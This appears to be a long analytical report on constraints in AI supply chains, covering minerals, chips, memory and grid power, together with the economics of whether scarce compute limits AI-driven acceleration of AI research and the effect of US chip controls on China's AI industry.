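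American manufacturers use about 19,000 kilograms of gallium a year, worth $11 million. At 5% interest, holding a year's supply would cost roughly half a million dollars a year plus storage, yet they hold 3,400 kilograms, enough for 65 days. One likely reason is that a company pays the whole cost of its stock, while its customers get much of the benefit. A reserve of metal also couldn't replace imports of finished gallium arsenide wafers, which reached 110,000 kilograms in 2025, unless someone turned the metal into wafers.

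Helium is cheap and vital but hard to store. Liquid helium slowly boils away in its containers, so large reserves have to hold the gas underground. The US government had such a reserve in Texas but sold it in 2024, less than two years before the war in the Gulf cut off Qatar's supply.

The largest new mineral reserve is Project Vault, which the United States announced in February 2026. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal lender, approved up to $10 billion in loans for it, according to EXIM's *What is Project Vault and the U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve?* Bloomberg Government's *Trump Launches $12 Billion Minerals Stockpile to Counter China* (2026) reports $1.67 billion in private capital. Manufacturers choose which of about 60 minerals to store, and they commit in advance to buy them at fixed prices, according to FDD's *“Project Vault” Takes Aim at Broken Critical Mineral Markets*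 (2026).

The reserve has been slow to start. The trading companies Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion in September, according to *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026). In mid-October the company that runs the reserve was still preparing to announce its first dozen or so manufacturers, which would borrow up to $1 billion to buy materials, according to the Chinese news report *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (金融界, 2026).

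A stockpile can be a backstop for manufacturers or a way to support new suppliers, as Musolino (2026) points out in *Key questions on how Project Vault can secure minerals supplies*. These aims conflict because a backstop should buy the cheapest metal available, which is often Chinese, while supporting new suppliers means paying more for metal from elsewhere. Project Vault will at first buy from anyone, including China, according to The Deep Dive's *US Launches $12 Billion Critical Mineral Stockpile Plan, Initially Sourcing from China*. The Pentagon's separate National Defense Stockpile leans towards supporting suppliers. It committed $2 billion in the 2026 financial year and used most of its critical-mineral awards to encourage American production, according to ExecutiveGov's *DLA Puts $2B Toward National Defense Stockpile Materials*.

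Defence contractors worry that Project Vault, the US mineral reserve, will compete with them for scarce metals and push up prices. The Export-Import Bank replied that the reserve is a "shock absorber", according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). The contractors are probably right about metals that are already in short supply. But the US uses only 2% of the gallium the world produces each year, so buying a year's worth of US consumption over twelve months should barely move the price.

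The best time to fill a reserve is when the material is easy to buy. American companies can buy Chinese gallium again while China's ban is suspended. Rare earths are harder to get. In September 2026, some Chinese suppliers were refusing to ship them to the United States because they feared Beijing's reaction, according to Sinha (2026) in *Mercuria commits $500 million to US strategic minerals reserve initiative*.

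Large transformers are durable and vital but expensive, and a spare built for one substation may not fit another. Many American utilities have agreed to share spares after an attack, and a company called Grid Assurance stores others for its subscribers. RAND recommends reserves of the most vulnerable and important grid components, along with more standard designs. The two proposals help each other. Suppose 20 utilities each depend on one transformer, which has a 3% chance of failing in the three years it takes to get a new one:

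a spare for each utility: 20 spares
one shared design: 3 spares are enough 99.7% of the time

The saving disappears if one storm or attack destroys many transformers at once. A standard design would also let a factory build units before it has a buyer, which could shorten waits even when nothing fails.

### Second sources and substitutes

A stockpile only buys time. If a ban lasts for years, manufacturers need another supplier or another material.

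New refineries outside China struggle to borrow because a price war could ruin them. Akimitsu therefore favours guaranteed purchases and price floors, which help refineries raise money. In July 2025 the Pentagon set a price floor for MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, guaranteeing it $110 per kilogram for its chief product for ten years. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50.

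Japan's experience suggests that reducing dependence on a dominant supplier takes years. After China cut its rare-earth shipments in 2010, Japan financed the Australian producer Lynas and encouraged manufacturers to use less rare-earth material. China's share of Japanese rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade.

Gallium is used in such small amounts that one project can matter. Alcoa plans a plant in Western Australia, with support from three governments, that would make about 100,000 kilograms a year, five times American consumption. By contrast, the Pentagon's $29.9 million award for gallium recovery in Louisiana pays for a demonstration plant, according to Schnebele.

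Substitution has worked well for cobalt. A cobalt-free battery chemistry grew from about 10% of the electric-car battery market in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025, Akimitsu reports. Rare earths have no comparable substitute in magnets yet. Magnets made without them are about a tenth as strong, and recyclers collect less than 5% of old magnets.

The evidence that government support can build lasting industries is stronger than many economists once thought. Akimitsu cites studies of South Korea's drive into heavy industry in the 1970s, which found gains that lasted for decades after the subsidies ended. French cotton spinning also benefited from Napoleon's blockade of British goods. But the best estimates of the overall gain from industrial policy are modest, and the research favours narrow support with clear conditions. These studies measure output and income, so they can miss the value of a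 plant that never makes money but keeps other factories open during a ban.

### What chip subsidies have produced

The United States set aside $39 billion for chip factories in its CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and added a tax credit, which is now 35%. TSMC's first Arizona factory, which received part of a $6.6 billion award, began volume production in late 2024. Its 30,000 wafers a month equal 10–12% of TSMC's advanced output in Taiwan.

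In July 2025 AMD's Lisa Su said that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than Taiwanese ones. Logic is about 13% of an accelerator's component cost, so even the higher premium adds little:

13% × 20% = 2.6%

Buyers can easily afford that. But packaging and the newest processes are still in Taiwan, so for now the Arizona fab offers limited protection against a blockade.

American subsidies will take longer to help with memory. Micron expects the first wafers from its Idaho fab in mid-2027, about five years after the law passed, and its president, Manish Bhatia, said new factories need a few more quarters to have a real effect on the market (The Business Times, *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*).

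Europe has made less progress. Its Chips Act aimed to raise the European Union's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, but the EU's auditors reported in 2025 that the European Commission expected only 11.7%. Intel cancelled a plant in Magdeburg for which Germany had offered about €10 billion. A TSMC-led plant in Dresden, backed by €5 billion of public money, is due to start production in 2027 and will make older kinds of chips for cars and industry.

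Japan has been faster. TSMC's subsidised plant in Kumamoto began mass production in December 2024, less than three years after construction started. It also makes older kinds of chip, though TSMC now plans 3-nanometre production at a second plant there. Japan is spending much more on Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027 but has never run a commercial fab.

So far, subsidies have helped carmakers more than AI companies. That help is worthwhile because the pandemic shortage hit carmakers hardest, but the main choke points for AI are still in Taiwan and South Korea.

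### Paying for capacity in advance

Private buyers can also pay suppliers to expand. Micron's first 16 multi-year agreements were mostly five-year "take-or-pay" contracts, which require the customer to pay for a minimum quantity of chips even if it doesn't want them. Micron announced $100 billion in revenue, which was the minimum it could enforce in court, according to S&P Global (2026). By the end of September, that minimum had risen to about $150 billion.

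The price range in many of these contracts decides who bears a loss. The ceiling in the first agreements was roughly the market price in the second quarter of 2026. The floor would give Micron a higher gross margin than its previous record, which was in the low 60s, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*. Micron's margin at the time was 84.9%. If costs stay the same and the old record was 62%, the floor works out as follows:

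price in mid-2026: 100
cost: 100 × (1 − 0.849) ≈ 15
price that gives a 62% margin: 15 ÷ (1 − 0.62) ≈ 40

If the contract price follows the market within the range, Micron absorbs a fall in prices of up to 60%, and the customer absorbs any fall beyond that. If the market price fell from 100 to 20, the customer would pay 40, twice what rivals without such a contract would pay.

The guarantee is also small relative to Micron's sales. Micron expected revenue of $61.5 billion in the quarter to November. At that rate, the guaranteed minimum of $150 billion equals about seven months of sales, spread over roughly five years. Customers have backed the agreements with $32 billion in deposits and other commitments, about a fifth of the minimum. If a large AI company went bankrupt, Micron might not collect much more than that company's share of the $32 billion.

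Some newer agreements fix the price, others set a quantity but no price, and those signed since the middle of the year have higher ceilings, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*. Micron returns deposits only in the later part of the term, so a customer goes without that cash for years. This favours rich buyers, although nine of the first 16 customers were smaller automotive suppliers. Micron has already committed most of its 2027 HBM, so a new AI chip company may find very little left.

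At first, advance-payment contracts mainly decide who gets the existing output, because factory space limits how much memory manufacturers can make. Micron expects its supply to grow by just over 20% in both 2027 and 2028. The contracts help total supply later, by giving the manufacturer enough confidence to build more factory space.

Turbine buyers pay to reserve factory slots at GE Vernova, and a buyer that drops out usually loses its fee. Losing the fee costs much less than cancelling a firm order, so reservations give the manufacturer less protection. Advance orders can also bring in new suppliers. In December 2025 the data-centre developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines, with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a turbine.

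### Data centres that can cut their demand

Grids have spare capacity in all but a few hours of the year. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated how much new load could use it. They took several years of hourly demand in 22 regions, which cover about 95% of peak demand in the US, and assumed that each grid could supply as much as it had at past peaks. They then added a constant new load to each region. Whenever the total would have exceeded the old peak, the new load had to cut back.

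| Share of yearly electricity given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Goldman Sachs expects American data-centre demand to grow by 17.5 gigawatts a year, so the middle figure equals more than five years of growth. The new load could keep at least half its power in nearly 90% of the hours when its supply was cut.

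These are upper estimates. The study leaves out bottlenecks in power lines, which often delay projects. It also doesn't model plants closed for repairs, which operators usually schedule for mild seasons when they expect low demand.

The cuts would cost a data centre little. Hardware and buildings for a one-gigawatt site cost about $6.7 billion a year, so leaving them idle 0.5% of the time wastes about $34 million. Waiting an extra year for a connection wastes 200 times as much if the site is otherwise finished. But the cuts come in heatwaves and cold spells, when customers still expect their AI services to work.

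A trial in Phoenix in May 2025 showed that some AI work can be delayed. Software from the startup Emerald AI slowed or paused less urgent jobs on 256 GPUs and cut their power use by 25% for three hours during peak electricity demand. Google has since signed contracts with two utilities to reduce its machine-learning work when electricity demand is high. But a 25% cut is smaller than the cuts the Duke calculation relies on in the worst hours, so data centres would have to cover the rest with batteries or generators. Most cuts would be short enough for batteries to cover.

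Texas requires some flexibility by law. Under Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, new sites of 75 megawatts or more must install equipment that lets grid operators cut them off in an emergency. Developers must also pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, which should discourage duplicate requests.

Federal rules have changed more slowly. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to consider faster grid-connection studies for large loads that agree to cut their use. That December FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to offer services to data centres that sit beside power plants and accept interruptions. These changes matter more than an emergency switch, because a flexible data centre still has to wait for the same upgrades if the operator studies it as though it will use full power at the peak.

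### Shortening the queue

Most American grid operators now study power projects in clusters, so one project's withdrawal has less effect on the results for the others, and projects share the cost of large upgrades. Several operators also require developers to prove they have land. But operators still mostly process projects in order of arrival, which Works in Progress blames for the growing backlog.

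Some grid operators have introduced fast tracks that use a scoring system to choose projects. Works in Progress proposes an auction instead, since developers know things that a score misses, such as whether the neighbours will object. An auction would discourage speculative requests, but the highest bid doesn't always come from the plant the grid most needs, so an operator could limit bidding to plants that can run at peak times.

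Texas uses a simpler method called "connect and manage", which lets a plant start operating before grid upgrades are finished if it agrees to reduce output when lines are full. This is a large part of why ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, connects projects faster than any other American operator. Other grids offer something similar, but developers of 87% of the capacity in their queues choose the slower option because only that one qualifies them for capacity payments. Letting plants connect early and qualify for the payments later would solve much of this problem.

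Works in Progress reports that grid operator PJM's $14.7 billion capacity auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects waiting to join its grid had been connected. That estimate assumes developers would have built those projects, which is doubtful for many of them.

### Rationing in a crisis

In an ordinary shortage, chips go to customers with contracts and then to the highest bidders. After a blockade of Taiwan, that could leave AI companies with chips while makers of medical equipment had none, so governments would probably step in.

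The main American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the government put a priority rating on an order for defence or emergency needs, and the supplier must accept that order and fill it before unrated ones. The law also protects the supplier if other customers sue over late deliveries. The priority powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they don't bind factories in Taiwan or South Korea.

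The EU's Chips Act has a narrower version. Once governments declare a crisis, the European Commission can order certain subsidised factories to serve critical sectors first. Since Europe makes almost none of the chips used for AI, this would help hospitals and carmakers more than data centres.

Rationing moves a shortage to someone else. In 2021, American priority orders helped domestic vaccine makers get filters and bags, but the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, complained that it could no longer get enough of them.

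Governments can act faster with electricity. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order power plants to run in an emergency. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department also allowed ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to call on backup generators at data centres. If that isn't enough, utilities cut off customers in turn, while trying to spare hospitals. In the Texas blackouts of February 2021, some utilities cut power to gas equipment that supplied power plants, which made the shortage worse. A rationing plan therefore needs an accurate list of critical users before the crisis starts.

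### How remedies fail

When several regions each build fabs to guard against a choke point, the world can end up with too much capacity. Suppose Taiwan keeps enough fabs to meet 90% of world demand for advanced chips and four other regions each build enough to meet 20%. The world could then make 170% of what it needs. Some spare capacity protects against disruptions, but at that level many fabs would lose money and their owners would ask for more subsidies. Governments also bid against each other for the same few companies, so part of the subsidy money goes to plants that TSMC or Micron would have built anyway.

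Companies may take bigger risks if they expect a rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" borrowing for AI chips. She withdrew the remark, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout. That promise would be hard to keep if hospitals or the military depended on a failing company's computing. A government could keep the data centres running while shareholders and lenders took their losses, but it would have to plan for this in advance.

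A ban on risky imports can do harm if it starts before an alternative exists. From 1 January 2027, American defence contractors can't use Chinese rare-earth magnets in military equipment, yet few manufacturers outside China make the specialised types in quantity. The contractors' trade association told the Financial Times that they couldn't cope without waivers, MiningMX reports. Grid equipment could be next, as the White House declared a national emergency in August 2026 over threats from foreign-made equipment. Broad import limits would lengthen the waits for transformers.

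Some remedies replace one dependence with another. Synthetic graphite made from petroleum coke can replace mined graphite, but China makes 91–94% of the synthetic graphite pure enough for batteries, according to Akimitsu, an even larger share than it has of mined graphite. Making synthetic graphite or silicon also takes a lot of cheap electricity. Western silicon smelters closed when power prices rose, and data centres that push prices higher will make the smelters harder to reopen.

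## Can scarce compute stop AI from speeding up AI research?

Stockpiles, subsidies and contracts can bring AI companies more chips, but most take years. AI could improve much faster than its hardware if it took over the research that makes models better. A better model would find better algorithms, which would make the next model better still, without any new chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the main objection, which is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a million AI researchers were already waiting for the same chips, adding more might achieve very little.

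### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe cases like this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r)

Y is research effort, which sets how fast algorithms improve. K is experimental compute, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and a is the weight on compute. r measures how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). When r is negative, the elasticity is below one and compute is a weak link, like the slow tasks in the wider economy.

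Set a at 0.5 and both inputs at 1, so that effort starts at 1. Then keep compute fixed and add labour without limit. If r is negative, Lʳ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term is left:

highest possible Y = 0.5^(1/r)
r = −0.4: 0.5^(−2.5) ≈ 5.7
r = −0.2: 0.5^(−5) = 32

The table shows what happens on the way there.

| r | Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
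|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The value of r makes little difference to the speed of research with ten times the labour, but with unlimited labour, a small change in r decides whether research becomes six times or a thousand times as fast. Nobody has come close to measuring r for AI research precisely enough to tell which.

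A high ceiling doesn't guarantee an explosion, because good ideas get harder to find. Suppose that today's effort would double the efficiency of algorithms in a year, and that each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If AI raised effort to its ceiling overnight, successive doublings would take this long:

ceiling of 5.7: 2 months, 4 months, 8 months, 17 months
ceiling of 32: 11 days, 23 days, 6 weeks, 3 months, 6 months, 12 months

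Under the low ceiling, algorithms become eight times as efficient in about 15 months, and after that they improve more slowly than they do today. Under the high ceiling, they become 32 times as efficient in just under a year. Scarce compute can therefore prevent an explosion and still allow a large gain in efficiency.

The number of chips wouldn't stay fixed. Doubling compute doubles the ceiling in this formula, so even the slower recent growth in chip sales would keep raising it.

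### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies did. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by buying far more of it per employee.

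They did the calculation in two ways:

- With raw compute as the input, the elasticity is 2.58. Labour and compute replace each other easily, and an explosion is at least possible.
- With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, meaning experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra researchers then add nothing unless the company can also run more big experiments.

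The results differ because experiments can get more expensive even as compute gets cheaper. Suppose the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold. An experiment that uses 1% of the compute in the largest run now costs five times as much. If researchers' pay rises by half, compute has become cheaper relative to researchers, but experiments have become more expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they were using it in place of people if it got relatively cheaper, or that they couldn't replace it with people if it got more expensive.

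It isn't obvious which version is right. The first has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

I would put little weight on either number.

Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. In the second version, this implies that each company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments throughout, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first version is fragile too. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below one, although the ceiling on research effort would still be roughly 300.

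### The argument over borrowed numbers

Writers at Epoch AI had no reliable estimate for AI research, so they used one from American factories, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7 (r = −0.4). They argued that at this value an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold, which fits the eightfold gain in the low-ceiling example.

Forethought thinks r for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because factory estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. The estimates also count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That is already above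 the ceiling of 5.7, which is supposed to hold for unlimited labour of any quality, though eight guesses are thin evidence.

Producers also adapt. Long-run estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because companies eventually invent methods that suit the inputs they have. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. They might rely more on small experiments, end failing experiments early or find better ways to use finished models, and only one such change has to work for them to avoid the bottleneck.

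The most important disagreement is about how many useful experiments a laboratory can run. When algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Their number doesn't rise, on this view, because the largest runs use the better algorithms too. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments fell a lot, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute.

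This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, and so against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. It is weaker against r = −0.4, because leading laboratories were also doubling or tripling their staff each year, which could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. It defines one as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without new hardware. It expects scarce compute to have little effect early on but thinks it could well slow progress after the first few tenfold gains.

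### The 15% threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found a way to test for acceleration without knowing r. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. It happens when three effects multiply to more than one:

return to research × effect of better models on research effort × effect of better algorithms on models > 1

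The return to research is how much algorithms improve, in percent, for each 1% of extra research effort. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year and research effort has also roughly tripled, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. For the effect of algorithms on models they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which gives a value of 6.5 in their units. The threshold for the remaining effect follows:

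1 × effect × 6.5 > 1
effect > 0.15

A model that scores one point higher therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

To estimate the actual effect, they started from February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Models gained 16 points between then and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive:

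4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point

That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold could easily be wrong. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress go as high as tenfold. If that were right and research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and there are signs of faster growth too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

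An acceleration could also be short, because AI might improve only the parts of training where results are easy to check. The other parts would then limit progress. In a test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, well before the returns to human work did.

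Better data would help more than better theory. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### What happened at Anthropic

In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study of the question so far. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

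METR saw no evidence that experimental compute or any other input would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it revised its assessment of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it had little confidence in the final version, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

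These findings don't show what would happen if the supply of chips were fixed, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this point with a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is a version of the formula with r = 0, so compute sets no ceiling but still matters a great deal. For example:

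AI makes researchers four times as productive: 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times the progress
research compute also quadruples: 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times the progress

Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI after allowing for growth in research compute, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. If Tadepalli is right, a chip shortage would remove much of the acceleration, even though METR saw no bottleneck while new chips were arriving.

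Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than the benchmarks show. The Indian Express reports that staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model scored less than five points higher, since 1.15⁵ ≈ 2. But the productivity figures came from informal polls and interviews. A shortage of experimental compute would explain the gap between 12-fold productivity and 1.9-fold progress, but exaggeration by the staff would explain it just as well.

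### Getting more from each experiment

Compute is less of a constraint if AI can choose better experiments. Suppose an AI system designs experiments so well that it needs only half the compute to learn as much as human researchers do. In the formula, this has the same effect as doubling K, which raises the ceiling at r = −0.4 from 5.7 to about 11. A second doubling would raise it to about 23. The gains can't continue forever, since even a perfectly chosen experiment takes some compute to run.

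Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But a win rate doesn't show how much compute the better decisions would save.

Any saving would apply to most of a laboratory's research compute. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Experiments therefore used about nine times as much compute as final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed they used a third as much. The error wouldn't change their results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but its size shows how little outsiders know about how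 laboratories divide their compute.

A laboratory can run more near-frontier experiments if its experimental compute grows faster than its largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If a laboratory's experimental compute quadrupled while its largest run doubled, it could run twice as many near-frontier experiments. Compute would then limit research less than sceptics fear. Forethought's historical argument would also be weaker for any years in which this happened, because laboratories wouldn't have had to improve their algorithms with fewer big experiments.

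Estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain, so the 15% threshold is too. The true threshold may be lower if recent models used less compute than outsiders think, because algorithms would then have improved faster, and it may be higher if they used more.

### Improvements that only work at scale

Better algorithms may depend on larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, has been about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier ones. Over five years, that compounds to about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for frontier ones.

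Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a simple formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 4 to 10 lifts capability from 40 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute. Real algorithms probably don't hit such a hard limit, but any dependence on scale would slow an explosion that relied on a fixed stock of chips.

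It would also weaken one of Forethought's replies to the sceptics, that AI researchers could learn what they need from small experiments. If an idea only helps large models, a laboratory could easily reject it after a small test.

On the other hand, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have much more reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed number of chips, as some university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, and nobody can infer it from past progress, because the leading companies have never gone long without getting more compute.

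### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

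The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project's lowest figure is nearly twice that, even though it covers a period that ends a year earlier. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

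Forecasts of acceleration already look cautious. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. By October 2026, Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising about twice as fast as before. Benchmark scores and effective compute are different measures, and Anthropic is only one company, but more than two years of the forecast period remained.

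A compute bottleneck is a poor reason to dismiss the forecasts for 2027. They could come true if research went three to five times as fast, which is possible with a fixed supply of chips even if r = −0.4. The bottleneck is a much better reason to doubt what some people expect to follow, because AI researchers would then have to increase efficiency by a factor of thousands on roughly the same hardware.

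## How constraints move risks elsewhere

When chips, memory or power run short, AI improves more slowly and people have more time to find its faults, but that does not necessarily make AI safer. The nearest thing to an experiment is China, where developers have had to work under American chip controls since 2022.

### What chip controls did to Chinese AI

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units and calculate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales four months before each building opened to estimate which chips it probably installed. They estimate that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, each with 0.76 times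 the computing power of an H100, plus 8,000 older chips, for a total of about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate for Horinger could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, but even the highest figure is about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Electricity isn't what holds Huawei back. China generated 2.4 times as much as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that cheap energy lets China make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China can't make that many. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of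 AI*, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable HBM and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte:

11 × 9 = 99, so Huawei makes about 1% as much computing power

The controls have had much less effect on the models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. That is a small gap for such a large difference in hardware. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, on Epoch AI's figures, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts its advantage at 16 times. At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, fourfold a year, a company would need well over seven months to make up either difference:

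7 times the compute: ln 7 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.4 years
16 times the compute: ln 16 ÷ ln 4 = 2 years

Chinese developers have closed much of the gap in several ways:

- Smuggling: traders had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.
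- Renting: foreign data centres supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.
- Learning from rivals: in distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Followers can also copy methods that others have already proved. Without such help China would be 13–14 months behind instead of six or seven, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*
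- Using Chinese chips: DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. TechNode reported in December that these chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. Answering users is an easier job for them than training a leading model.

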